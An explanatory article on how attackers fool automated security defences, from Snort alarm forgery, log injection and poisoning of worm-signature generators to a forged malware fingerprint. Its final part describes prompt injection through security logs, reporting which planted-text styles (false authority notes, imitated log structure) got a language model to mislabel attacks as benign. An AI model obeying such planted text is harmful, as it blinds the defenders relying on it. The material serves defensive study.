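# Deceiving automated security agents with decoys and planted signals

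## What does an automated defender see, and what can it do?

Organisations have long used software to watch their computers for intruders. An intrusion detection system reads network traffic or stored records and raises an alarm when something resembles an attack, and a prevention system also tries to stop the attack. In 2007, the US standards institute already called such systems an essential part of nearly every organisation's security infrastructure (NIST, 2007). Newer products add a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reads the alarms, looks up further records, reaches a conclusion and sometimes acts on it. A security agent is an AI system that uses tools to do security work in several steps, whether it defends a network, investigates an incident or attacks.

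Automated defenders depend on signals. A signal is any observation used to decide whether an attack is under way, such as a log entry, an alert or a scanner's score for a file. Many signals contain material that the attacker wrote. For example, anyone who sends a request to a website supplies part of the website's record of that request. An attacker can exploit this with a planted signal, which is one created or altered to change what the defence concludes. Defenders also use deception, by placing decoys (fake systems, files, accounts or credentials) for an intruder to find and act on. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password, that raises an alert when someone uses it.

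Most of what an automated defender sees is telemetry, the data that a computer system records about itself. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues divide telemetry into logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load) and traces (the route of one request through the programs that handle it). The people who watch it work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to alerts. The SANS Institute (2025), which trains security staff, describes a baseline SOC as ten full-time people who keep watch around the clock.

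### From a log entry to containment

An online shop's web server receives a request for a file whose name suggests a backup of the customer database. The file does not exist, so the server returns the error code 404, "not found", and adds a line to its log. The line records the time, the network address the request came from, the web address requested, the error code, and the browser identification string, a short text that the requesting software supplies to identify itself. Either a criminal looking for carelessly stored files or a search engine following a dead link could have left this line.

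Whether the line leads to an alert depends on the detector. A fixed rule might trigger an alert when one source address causes more than 100 not-found (404) errors in five minutes. Pasquini and colleagues give an excess of 404 errors within a time window as a typical example. Another rule might compare each requested address with a list of known attack patterns. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* calls this signature-based detection and contrasts it with anomaly detection, which reports departures from a statistical definition of normal. The shop's single request doesn't trigger the counting rule, and it matches the list only if the list includes backup files.

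Engineers train a classifier on past requests labeled "harmless" or "malicious", and it learns to turn the features of a new request (its length, its unusual characters, how rare the browser string is) into a score. The defender picks a threshold, and every score above it raises an alert. A language-model agent usually comes in after this point. Pasquini and colleagues describe a cycle in which a rule, an anomaly detector or a person's message activates the agent, which then investigates on its own. An agent could read every log line as it arrives, but it would have to read nearly all of them only to find they were harmless, and cloud providers' logs alone can run to thousands of records an hour.

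Suppose the visitor now asks for two hundred more files of the same kind and the counting rule fires. The alert joins a queue with many others. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents named alerts from laptops, servers and other endpoints as a trigger for a response, 78% automated alerts from the central system that collects an organisation's logs, and 77% user reports.

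Triage means sorting this queue into alerts to dismiss, investigate or act on. A fixed rule uses a label that someone attached in advance, such as "low severity unless the server holds payment data". A classifier ranks alerts by score, so the strangest come first, but an analyst still has to find out what happened. The agent can try to find out for itself by searching the stored telemetry over several rounds. For example, it can check whether this source address fetched anything or tried to log in, and whether the shop's inventory lists a database backup on this server. Each answer shapes the next query. When it finishes searching, the agent writes a diagnosis and a proposed response.

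More searching does not always help an automated defender. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, argue that an agent with unrestricted access to a cloud account's history will keep retrieving records until its context window is full, mostly with records of harmless activity. They expect the agent to raise the same false alarms as ordinary monitoring.

The last step is containment, a response that limits an attack, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or revoking a credential. A rule can include a fixed action, such as blocking the source address for an hour. A classifier produces only a number, so engineers have to set a threshold that triggers an action. An agent chooses both the action and its target. In *OpenSec*, a simulated incident-response environment by Barnes (2026), the defending agent can query logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block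 a domain, reset a user's account and file a report. Some agents have wider powers, including command-line access to the machines they look after. For the shop, blocking the visitor's address may be enough. If the agent had also found a successful login from that address, it would have reason to reset the account.

An automated defender needs fewer steps to get from request to response if the shop has placed a decoy backup file at the requested address. The first request for the file then raises an alert because, according to Manivannan and Alharthi, no legitimate workflow would need to reach a decoy. The file might contain a honeytoken, such as a fake database password, and a later attempt to log in with that password would show that someone had read the file. Few SOCs work this way yet. Only about a quarter of Crowley's respondents counted evidence from decoys among their triggers.

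### Who can write which signal

In the shop's log line, the server generated the time and the error code, but it copied the requested address and the browser string from the visitor's request. The table sorts common signals by how much control an outsider has over them. An outsider here is someone who can reach the public website but has not broken into anything.

| Outsider's control | Signal | Where the content comes from | What an outsider can do |
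|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Browser identification string | The visiting software sends it | Claim to be any browser, or send other text |
| Free choice | Requested address and parameters | The visiting software sends them | Ask for things that do not exist; the log still records the request |
| Free choice | Attempted username | Whoever fills in the login form | Enter a real employee's name, or text that is no name at all |
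| Free choice | File name and contents | The author of the file | Put anything in an upload or an email attachment |
| Within limits | Source address | The server observes the connection | Connect from a rented, hijacked or shared machine; the server's reply must still reach the sender |
| Within limits | Timing | The server's clock | Choose when to send a request, without being able to backdate it |
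| Within limits | Volume | The server counts requests | Add traffic, up to the capacity available, without removing anyone else's |
| None without a break-in | Identity-provider records of successful sign-ins and permissions | The service that checks passwords and grants access | Nothing, unless the outsider first obtains a working credential |
| None without a break-in | The defender's own inventory | The defender's staff and tools | Nothing, unless the outsider first gains access to the inventory |

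Manivannan and Alharthi similarly divide the fields in cloud storage logs into those the client supplies and those the provider derives itself. The client supplies object names, request parameters and browser strings, which the provider records word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi class the source address as provider-derived. The provider observes the address directly, so the record is accurate, but the visitor still decides which machine to connect from. Unrelated people can also share an address, so an investigation that groups events by address alone may merge them into a single suspect.

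When a defender calculates a signal, whoever supplies the inputs can influence the result. The visitor decides how many 404 errors the shop's software counts, and a scanner scores a file from contents that an outsider wrote. An alert may quote the requested address and so carry the visitor's words from the log into the SOC's queue. A fixed rule only compares the characters in those words, but a language model interprets their meaning. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model treats text in the material it is given as an instruction.

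The table also holds only if the logging software keeps its fields separate. Pasquini and colleagues describe log injection, an older family of attacks that works when a program writes untrusted input into a log without cleaning it. An outsider can then forge whole entries or cut others short, and so control fields that only the server should write.

Records in the last two rows are harder to fake, but they can still mislead. When an attacker signs in with a developer's stolen password, the identity provider writes an authentic record of a successful sign-in. The record is accurate, but a reader would naturally assume that the developer had signed in. Manivannan and Alharthi start from this problem, noting that an intruder with working credentials lists and reads files through the same operations as a developer or a maintenance script, so no single event distinguishes the intruder.

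How serious an attack is therefore depends a great deal on how much access it needs. Pasquini and colleagues note that two earlier studies of misled defence systems assumed an attacker with privileged access inside the target, who could tamper with telemetry. Their own attacker has access only to the public interface and works through fields that any visitor can fill in.

### Hiding an attack and faking one

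An adversary who controls some of the signals can try to cause a false negative, where a detector fails to report a real attack, or a false positive, where it raises an alarm over legitimate activity. Evasion is the attempt to cause a false negative by making a real attack look harmless. At the shop, the visitor could spread the 200 requests over a day, so that no five-minute window holds more than 100, and copy the identification string of a common browser.

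A successful evasion does more harm the longer it lasts. In Barnes's simulation, the attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches the data, and finally tries to exfiltrate it. Each stage that passes unnoticed leaves the defender with more to repair and less time to prevent the loss. Crowley similarly points out that SOCs that wait for alerts will miss adversaries who know how to stay below the alerting threshold.

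The opposite aim is an induced false alarm, an alert that an adversary causes on purpose when the attack it reports is not happening. For example, the visitor to the shop could send requests that match the list of attack patterns without intending to follow them up. Such an alert does not quite fit the textbook definition of a false positive, because the traffic that triggers it is hardly legitimate. The detector may even have worked as designed, since the pattern it looks for was present.

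False alarms take up analysts' time. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper with a commercial sponsor, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. At that rate, 48 additional alerts use up one analyst's eight-hour day, and sending them may take almost no effort. Automated triage reduces this workload, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to trigger a response that does damage of its own. Barnes gives the standard examples of isolating the wrong server, which takes production down, and blocking the wrong domain, which breaks business services. If the shop's visitor shares a source address with paying customers, an automatic block shuts them out as well. The adversary has then used the defence to cause an outage that would otherwise have required a real attack.

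Lowering the alert threshold makes evasion harder but false alarms easier to induce. Even without an adversary, false alarms can outnumber real ones because attacks are rare among ordinary events. To balance missed attacks against false alarms, a defender would need to measure both, and few do. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 25% of the practitioners surveyed track the share of real threats that their AI tools catch, and 17% track the false-positive rate as a formal metric.

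### How far organisations let agents act

Surveys from 2026 disagree widely on how many SOCs use agents. The security start-up Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US and found that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May (Infosecurity Magazine, *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*). In an October survey by the security firm Flashpoint, 25% of teams were actively using agentic AI and another 20% were piloting it (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). Part of the gap probably comes from what respondents count as an agent. The analyst firm Gartner estimates that AI assistants inside existing security products are at 20% to 50% of the market and stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5%, according to the vendor Dropzone AI (2026).

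The surveys also differ on how much authority the agents have, though high or full autonomy is a minority practice in all three. In Strike48's poll, 47% of teams keep humans executing or pre-approving the agents' actions, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy, so in 53% of teams agents can take at least some actions without a human approving each one first. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, 14% of respondents let AI take some remediation actions independently, while 70% require human approval. High autonomy was reported by 18% of chief information security officers but only 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the daily work. In Bromiley's survey, 7% of AI users call their deployment fully autonomous, although 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response and 47% for investigating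 incidents.

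## How have deployed detectors been fooled?

Attackers were manipulating automated defences long before those defences included language models. Rule-based detectors, automatic blockers and classifiers all rely on something a program can check quickly, such as a string of characters in a packet or a log line, and an attacker can find out what they check. Some of the cases below involve products in everyday use. The poisoning attacks involve research systems that were never widely deployed, but any detector that learns from what attackers send has the same weakness.

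### False alarms on demand

Snort is a free network intrusion detection system that compares each packet (the small unit in which computers exchange data) with a list of rules. One of its early rules looks for Netbus, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. The rule raises an alarm when a packet leaves the organisation's network from port 12345 with the SYN and ACK markers set, which computers use to accept a new connection. A machine running Netbus sends this packet when someone connects to it. But anyone who can build a packet with the same port number and markers can set off the alarm, even if no machine on the network has Netbus.

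Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, wrote a tool that builds custom packets and used it to imitate almost every signature in Snort's rule files, so they could trigger several hundred different alarms. They called the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. It worked because Snort relied only on matching single packets to rules, and an outsider could produce a matching packet at will.

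Patton and colleagues kept their tool private, but they knew of three similar, independently written ones: Snot, Stick and Trichinosis. They knew most about Stick, which sent 450 attack patterns from random source addresses within two seconds. The SANS Institute's staffing calculation allows ten minutes per alert, so a single burst would keep one analyst busy for 75 hours. Patton and colleagues thought a few well-chosen alarms would be more dangerous than a flood, because they expected a competent administrator to recognise a flood and take countermeasures.

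An attacker can fake the source address so that an innocent organisation appears to be attacking the target. A more patient attacker can repeat some suspicious-looking but harmless activity until the administrator investigates it, marks it as a false positive and filters it out. The attacker then uses the same activity for a real intrusion, so the filter hides it. Patton and colleagues called this target conditioning. They also warned that a defender who knows that some alarms are forged may stop trusting the true ones too.

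The paper supported these uses with argument rather than experimental results. Its experiment showed only that forged packets trigger rules in one version of Snort (1.6.3). It included no analysts, so it couldn't show how often a person would be misled.

Patton and colleagues' main remedy was for the detector to track connections. At the time, detectors inspected each packet on its own to save processing power. A normal connection starts with a handshake of three packets: a request, an acceptance and a confirmation. A detector that looks for the handshake can ignore a lone packet that only resembles part of an attack. An attacker who fakes the source address will struggle to complete the handshake, because the target's reply goes to the fake address. For the Netbus rule, placing a sensor on each side of the firewall would also help. A genuine acceptance starts inside the network and passes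 the inner sensor first, while a forged one arrives from outside.

The remedy doesn't work for UDP, a simpler protocol that has no handshake to check. An attacker willing to use a real address can also complete the handshake and then send traffic that matches a rule. This still triggers a false alarm, although the attacker can no longer choose whom to blame.

### Log lines that ban a stranger

A person usually reviewed Snort's alarms before any response, but DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban respond automatically. These free tools protect servers against password guessing by reading the login service's log and blocking any address with too many failed logins. Cid (2007) announced on a security mailing list that an outsider could choose addresses and make all three tools block them.

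Cid's article *Log injection* explains how the attack on DenyHosts worked. If a visitor's software opens the connection with something other than a valid protocol version, the login service logs an error that quotes the visitor's text and ends with the visitor's true address. Cid sent text worded like the log message for a refused login, with somebody else's address in it. DenyHosts searched for that message anywhere in a line, so it matched the quoted text and took the address from there instead of the true one at the end of the line. After five repetitions, the default limit, DenyHosts blocked the address Cid had supplied.

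He then replaced the address with the word "all". DenyHosts keeps its blocks in a file where that word means every address, so the server refused logins from everyone. According to its website, DenyHosts had more than 6,000 users at the time. BlockHosts had a similar weakness in how it read file-transfer logs, because a visitor could put the false address in the username.

All three tools relied only on the wording of a log line and didn't check which part of it the visitor had written. Adding a single character was enough to fix DenyHosts, because it made the search pattern match only at the end of a line. BlockHosts and fail2ban already had patches when the article appeared. DenyHosts had no official patch yet, though Launchpad's *CVE-2007-4323*, a public bug report, records that later releases of Ubuntu contained a fix. Cid disclosed that he had written OSSEC, another tool that reads logs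 and blocks addresses, and said it did not have the flaw.

Ormandy (2007) objected to the announcement the next day. He said he had reported several such attacks in 2006 and had told the tools' developers that there were undoubtedly more. He considered the software "fundamentally flawed". Cid answered that the earlier attacks had put the address in the username field, that fail2ban and DenyHosts had since closed that route, and that his own attack used the message about a bad protocol version. This answer rather supports Ormandy, since the developers had repaired one field and within a year somebody had found another that reached the same log. A more thorough repair would have the login service record the visitor's text and address separately, so that no text could pass for an address.

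### Teaching a detector the wrong lesson

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) moved faster than analysts could write signatures for them, so researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically from captured traffic. A worm's author could influence those systems because the captured traffic included whatever the worm sent.

Polygraph, a research system from 2005, is the best-studied example. It was designed to catch polymorphic worms, which change most of their bytes with every copy. Some bytes usually have to stay the same because they trigger the flaw in the victim's software, and Polygraph searches for those. It starts with two pools of flows (a flow is the data sent over one connection). The innocuous pool holds normal traffic, and the suspicious pool holds flows that another program has flagged, for instance because they went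 to a honeynet, a group of decoy machines. Polygraph then looks for tokens (strings of bytes) that are common in the suspicious pool. So it relies on one signal, the difference in content between the two pools.

Polygraph can turn tokens into a signature in three ways. A conjunction signature requires every token that the suspicious flows share, in any order, and a token-subsequence signature requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token *t* a score:

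score(*t*) = log [ P(*t* in a suspicious flow) / P(*t* in an innocuous flow) ]

Polygraph adds up the scores of all the tokens in a new flow and flags the flow if the total exceeds a threshold. Its designers reported that the system could cope even if 80% of the flows in the suspicious pool did not come from the worm.

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues examined what would happen if the worm's author designed the noise, and they described an attack on the Bayes signature.

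1. Before releasing the worm, the attacker studies ordinary web traffic and picks a string that appears in roughly 5% to 20% of requests, such as the name and version of a browser.
2. Each time the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a fake flow. The fake can't infect anything. It contains short, overlapping pieces of the chosen string.
3. The program that fills the suspicious pool sees two flows from the same source to the same target at about the same time, and it puts both into the pool.
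4. Polygraph finds the pieces in about half of the suspicious flows and in far fewer normal ones. It adds each piece to the signature as a separate token with its own positive score.
5. An ordinary request that contains the whole string also contains all of its pieces, so it collects all of their scores.

A simplified calculation shows why this is enough. In the experiments, the bytes that the worm needed appeared in 0.007% of innocuous flows. If they appear in half of the suspicious pool, their score is log(0.5/0.00007), or about 8.9. Suppose the chosen string appears in 10% of normal requests, and each of its six pieces is about as common as the whole. If each piece also appears in half of the suspicious pool, it scores log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. Polygraph adds the six scores as if the pieces were independent, even though they usually appear together, so an innocent request containing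 the string scores about 9.7, which is higher than the worm's score.

In one test with ten worm copies and ten fakes, no threshold worked. The highest threshold that caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous flows, and any higher threshold missed all the worms.

The attacker needs a different trick against the other two kinds of signature. Polygraph sorts the suspicious flows into groups and gives priority to those whose shared tokens are rare in normal traffic, so the attacker copies some random bytes from each worm into the fake that travels with it. Those bytes are rarer than the ones the exploit needs, so Polygraph tends to pair each worm with its own fake and build a signature from bytes that no later copy will contain. A single fake flow can carry both tricks. Perdisci and colleagues simulated the combined attack with two sets of chosen strings, and the table gives the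 share of runs in which Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature.

| Type of signature | First set (45 runs), one fake per worm | First set, two fakes | Second set (20 runs), one fake per worm | Second set, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

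Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise, or one fake per worm, could stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. Their figures support this for Bayes and conjunction signatures used alone, but a defender who generated all three kinds would still have got at least one useful signature in 56% of the first set of runs and 80% of the second. With two fakes per worm, those shares fell to 38% and 15%. They did few runs, and tested their own version of Polygraph, written from the published description, because the original software was not public. Still, the results show that a system can tolerate 80% accidental noise and fail against 50% to 67% deliberate noise.

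*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) points out that a defender can keep fakes out of the suspicious pool by running each flow against monitored software and keeping only the flows that take it over. But it also shows that correctly labeled flows are not enough, using attacks made only of genuine worms against Polygraph, which the three researchers had designed themselves.

In the dropped red herring attack, every copy of the worm at first carries several hundred unnecessary tokens. A conjunction signature requires every token that the samples share, including the unnecessary ones. As soon as the defender distributes the signature, the worm leaves out one of these tokens, and the signature no longer matches. The defender captures a new sample and updates the signature, and the worm drops another token. A worm that starts with 400 unnecessary tokens can do this 400 times.

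Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while the defender watched 1,000 addresses. When the worm was polymorphic but used no red herrings, the defender needed five samples and stopped it after 4,990 infections. With the dropped red herring attack, the worm infected 330,000 machines. The model assumes that every new signature reaches all sites instantly, which gives the defender an important advantage.

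The worm in that attack has to find out when a new signature is in force. A simpler version avoids this by including each unnecessary token with probability *p*. If there are α such tokens and the defender has *s* samples, about α*p*^*s* tokens will appear in all the samples by chance and end up in the signature. A new copy of the worm contains all of those with probability *p* raised to that number, so the expected share of worms that the signature misses is

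1 − *p*^(α*p*^*s*)

With 400 tokens and *p* = 0.995, a signature built from 200 samples would still miss about half of all new copies of the worm. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula by running an altered version of a real exploit against Polygraph's conjunction learner. In their model, this simpler attack with *p* = 0.999 let the worm reach 305,000 machines.

Bayes signatures resist both of these attacks because Polygraph sets their threshold by the false positives in normal traffic, so tokens that never occur in that traffic don't affect the threshold. Newsome and colleagues overcame this by choosing tokens that tend to occur together in a small share of normal requests. Each worm carries only some of the tokens, while those normal requests contain all of them and score higher. The defender then has to block those requests or let the worm through.

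An attacker's goal might also be to get normal requests blocked. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) used a signature generator, Autograph, to shut down the service it was meant to protect. Autograph treats a machine as a scanner if it tries to connect to too many addresses where nothing answers, and from then on counts everything the machine sends as suspicious. Chung and Mok had two of their machines behave like scanners and then repeatedly send parts of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph generated signatures from those parts, and a firewall that applied the signatures would have blocked every visitor's request for that page. The attacker can choose to block a single page or a whole site.

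As a safeguard, Autograph kept a list of strings from normal traffic that it would not use as signatures. It built the list by dividing each request into blocks. Chung and Mok cut the request at different points, which produced new blocks that were not on the list. In a later paper, they argued that comparing new signatures with a store of normal traffic doesn't solve the problem, and they described two more attacks that this comparison can't stop. Having a person approve each signature would help, but it would lose the speed that made automatic signatures attractive.

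The slides of *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a talk on a 2008 paper, present lower bounds on how long any algorithm that extracts patterns in this way takes to find a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples. A better algorithm may therefore shorten the delay, but it can't remove it. No real worm is known to have used these attacks on a signature generator. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues noted that nobody had yet widely deployed one, so worm authors had little reason to try.

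### Hiding an attack among innocent features

Spam filters were in wide use by then, and spammers had a strong incentive to fool them. A statistical spam filter resembles Polygraph's Bayes signature. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence from a message's words into a total score. Words typical of legitimate mail lower the score. The filter relies only on this score, and the sender controls every word that goes into it. In a good word attack, the sender adds enough words typical of legitimate mail to bring a spam message under the threshold without changing the sales pitch.

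Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words an attacker must add to spam to get it past two common types of filter. An attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. If the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough. Attackers can often run such tests, because many filters are available to anyone who opens an email account.

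A designer can stop this attack by never letting a feature count in a message's favour. Polygraph's Bayes signature already worked this way. It used only tokens that were more common in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic, so nothing a worm added could make its traffic look less suspicious. But the signature was still open to attacks that made harmless traffic look malicious. A spam filter that ignored all signs of legitimate mail would probably block more legitimate mail.

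The good word attack reappeared in 2019 against Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which was built around a classifier that scored files before they ran. Researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber analyzed the product and found that it favored certain programs, including a popular video game. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they copied strings of text from the game's program file and appended them to known malware. The added text didn't change what the malware did when it ran, but the classifier now rated all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 as safe, along with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384 malicious files.

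Skylight called this a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance replied that the technique was not universal, but that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said that it had corrected the scoring in its cloud service and would send an update to customers' machines within days. Both accounts can be right, because other components on a customer's computer might have stopped malware that the classifier scored as "safe". But the classifier was the product's main selling point, and text that has no effect on a program's behaviour had changed its score from malicious to safe for most of the sample.

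Cylance's error was specific to that product and that year. More recent research has tried to measure how well learned detectors handle difficult files in general. A classifier can score well on a random sample of malware because most malware is easy to recognise. *EMBER2024* (Joyce et al., 2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million files for training and testing such classifiers, including a separate "challenge" set of malware that a group of antivirus products at first failed to detect. A good result on the challenge set is better evidence of a classifier's ability than a good average. It still doesn't prove that the classifier would withstand an adversary like Skylight, because the files got past other products and nobody tailored them to the classifier under test. The labels are also less certain than they look, since antivirus vendors sometimes copy one another's verdicts.

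Some newer malware carries text written for the language models that may analyse it, whereas the strings Skylight added to files only had to resemble a harmless program.

### A forged fingerprint: Olympic Destroyer

A planted signal can also change the conclusion about who is responsible for an attack without affecting whether the attack is detected. On 9 February 2018, around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' website and wireless network and left some visitors unable to print their tickets. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, spread through networks using stolen passwords and made the machines it reached unusable. Within days, security companies had publicly linked it to North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, citing different similarities in the code.

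The most convincing clue was a part of the file called the Rich header. Microsoft's development tools add this header to the programs they build, and it lists the tools and versions used. Unrelated programs seldom have exactly the same list, so analysts can use it as a fingerprint of the computer that built a file. Windows does not need the header to run the program, so an attacker can replace it without breaking the program.

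The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that its system for comparing malware had found an exact match between the Rich header of the data-wiping component and one from earlier malware by Lazarus, a group that many researchers connect with North Korea. The header matched no other file in the company's collection, clean or malicious. An automated system that relied on this signal alone would have attributed the malware to Lazarus with great confidence.

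Some of Kaspersky's researchers had investigated an affected site in South Korea, and the attackers' motives and methods there did not fit what the researchers knew of Lazarus. So they went back to the file and checked the header against the rest of the program. According to the header, the attackers had built the program with a version of Microsoft's tools from the late 1990s. But those tools could not have produced the code, because it referred to a component of .NET, a Microsoft platform that did not exist until several years later. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file to frame Lazarus.

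The exact match had been misleading because an attacker could copy the header. A perfect match with one group's malware and with nothing else would be very strong evidence if only a development tool could write the header into a file, but a copied header would match just as well. Searching for more files with the same header could not have separated the two explanations. The researchers needed a feature that would look different in each case, and they found one in the code, because changing it to suit the header would have meant rebuilding the program with tools some twenty years old. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

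## Can attackers instruct a security agent through the logs and files it reads?

In the earlier cases, attackers could only supply text that matched a pattern or shifted a score. With prompt injection, an attacker who expects a language model to read a log can write instructions in the log about what the model should conclude or do next.

### Why a log entry can work as an instruction

When an analyst asks a security agent about last night's alerts, software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved log entries into a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), called the prompt. The language model then predicts how the sequence should continue. The software can add labels marking each part, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a stranger's instructions in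 a log, but doesn't guarantee it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. David C, who wrote the article and is a technical director at the NCSC, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a careless program passes them on to the database. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by having the program send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. The log-reading tools that Cid attacked needed much the same fix. That fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and untrusted text through the same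 channel.

Any program that gives outside text to a model has this weakness, but security work is unusually exposed to it. An attacker targeting an assistant that reads web pages or documents has to place text where a user will later retrieve it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a security log collects hostile traffic on purpose, so the attacker's text gets there with no extra effort. For example, someone probing an online shop's database can write in the request's browser identification string that the request is harmless. A firewall that logs the requests it blocks can still pass this text to the model.

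### Which planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested how well such notes work. Their attacker can send traffic to a public service but has no password and no access to the internal network, and knows only that some language model will read the logs. The model has no tools, so it can't block anything or delete evidence, and the attacker's only aim is to make its answer wrong.

They wrote a program that generated artificial logs of attacks such as database probes, password guessing and data smuggled out through domain-name lookups. Each test used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The program added planted text to one field of every malicious log, always a field that an outsider controls, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, processed the logs one by one. The planted text came in four classes:

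- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the entry harmless.
- A false claim of authority (Pandey and Bhujang call it "persona hijack") poses as a note from the security team, which has supposedly approved the entry already.
- Imitated structure copies the markers that show where a log entry ends and adds a forged verdict after them. The verdict then looks like an analyst's finding instead of part of the log.
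- Disguised text resembles encoded or machine-generated data, which might get it past a keyword filter.

The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang counted a planted instruction as successful if the model labelled a malicious log benign, or if it recommended doing nothing or argued against escalation. For summaries, the instruction succeeded if the model accepted it, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was benign when the log contradicted this.

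They ran every combination of the four classes and three tasks undefended and with each of three defences, making 48 conditions. The first defence is a structured prompt, which puts each field between tags and labels the contents as untrusted data. The second adds a keyword filter, which replaces likely injection phrases before they reach the model. The third combines the structured prompt with restricted output, which limits the answer to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence. The table gives the share of the 120 malicious logs on which the attack succeeded. It leaves out disguised text, which failed every time.

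| Task | Planted text | No defence | Structured prompt | With keyword filter | With restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
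| Recommendation | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Disguised text failed every time, which provides a rough control. It suggests that GPT-4o-mini could reliably recognise the attacks in these logs when the added text had no effect, so the planted text, rather than the difficulty of the logs, probably caused the failures in the table.

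Direct overrides, once the standard example of prompt injection, never changed a label in these tests. Pandey and Bhujang think model developers now train specifically against the well-known phrases. Their simple simulator, built from the results of earlier research, had predicted that direct overrides would succeed on 92% of undefended labels. Testing a security product only with crude overrides would give a reassuring result but show little about whether other injections work.

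Without a defense, false authority corrupted the model's labels for 82 of 120 logs (68%). The model could notice the signs of an attack and still mislabel the log, because a note saying that the security team had approved the entry gave it a reason to discount those signs. Summaries were even easier to corrupt, perhaps because writing one involves more decisions, such as which evidence matters, what to leave out, and how to express doubt. In one example, the model described an unmistakable database attack as routine application traffic.

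Most of the corrupted summaries would be hard to catch automatically. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none of the undefended summaries attacked with imitated structure carried an explicit "benign" label, although 96% of them omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched for the label would have found nothing. (The count can't be quite right, since the routine-traffic summary did state that the entry had a benign classification.)

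Averaged over all tasks and attack classes, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with the structured prompt, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because half of the attacks included hardly ever worked and an attacker has no reason to use those. If the attacker picks the best class for each task, the average success rate is 68% without a defence, 26% with the keyword filter and 30% with restricted output. The margin of error on a single rate is about seven to nine percentage points, so the last two figures don't reliably show which defence is better, but both are more than double the 11.8% average for restricted output.

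### Why restricted output does not repair the reading

Restricted output had the best average, yet false authority succeeded on 33% of labels under it and on only 15% with the structured prompt alone. The template limits only how the model words its result, after the forged note has already influenced how it weighs the evidence. A model that has misclassified a database attack as routine traffic will choose the sentence for routine traffic. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice of answers makes the problem worse, because a small influence from the forged note is then enough to change the answer to "benign", but they did not test that explanation separately. Restricted output is still useful because it stops the attacker's own words from reaching the analyst or another program.

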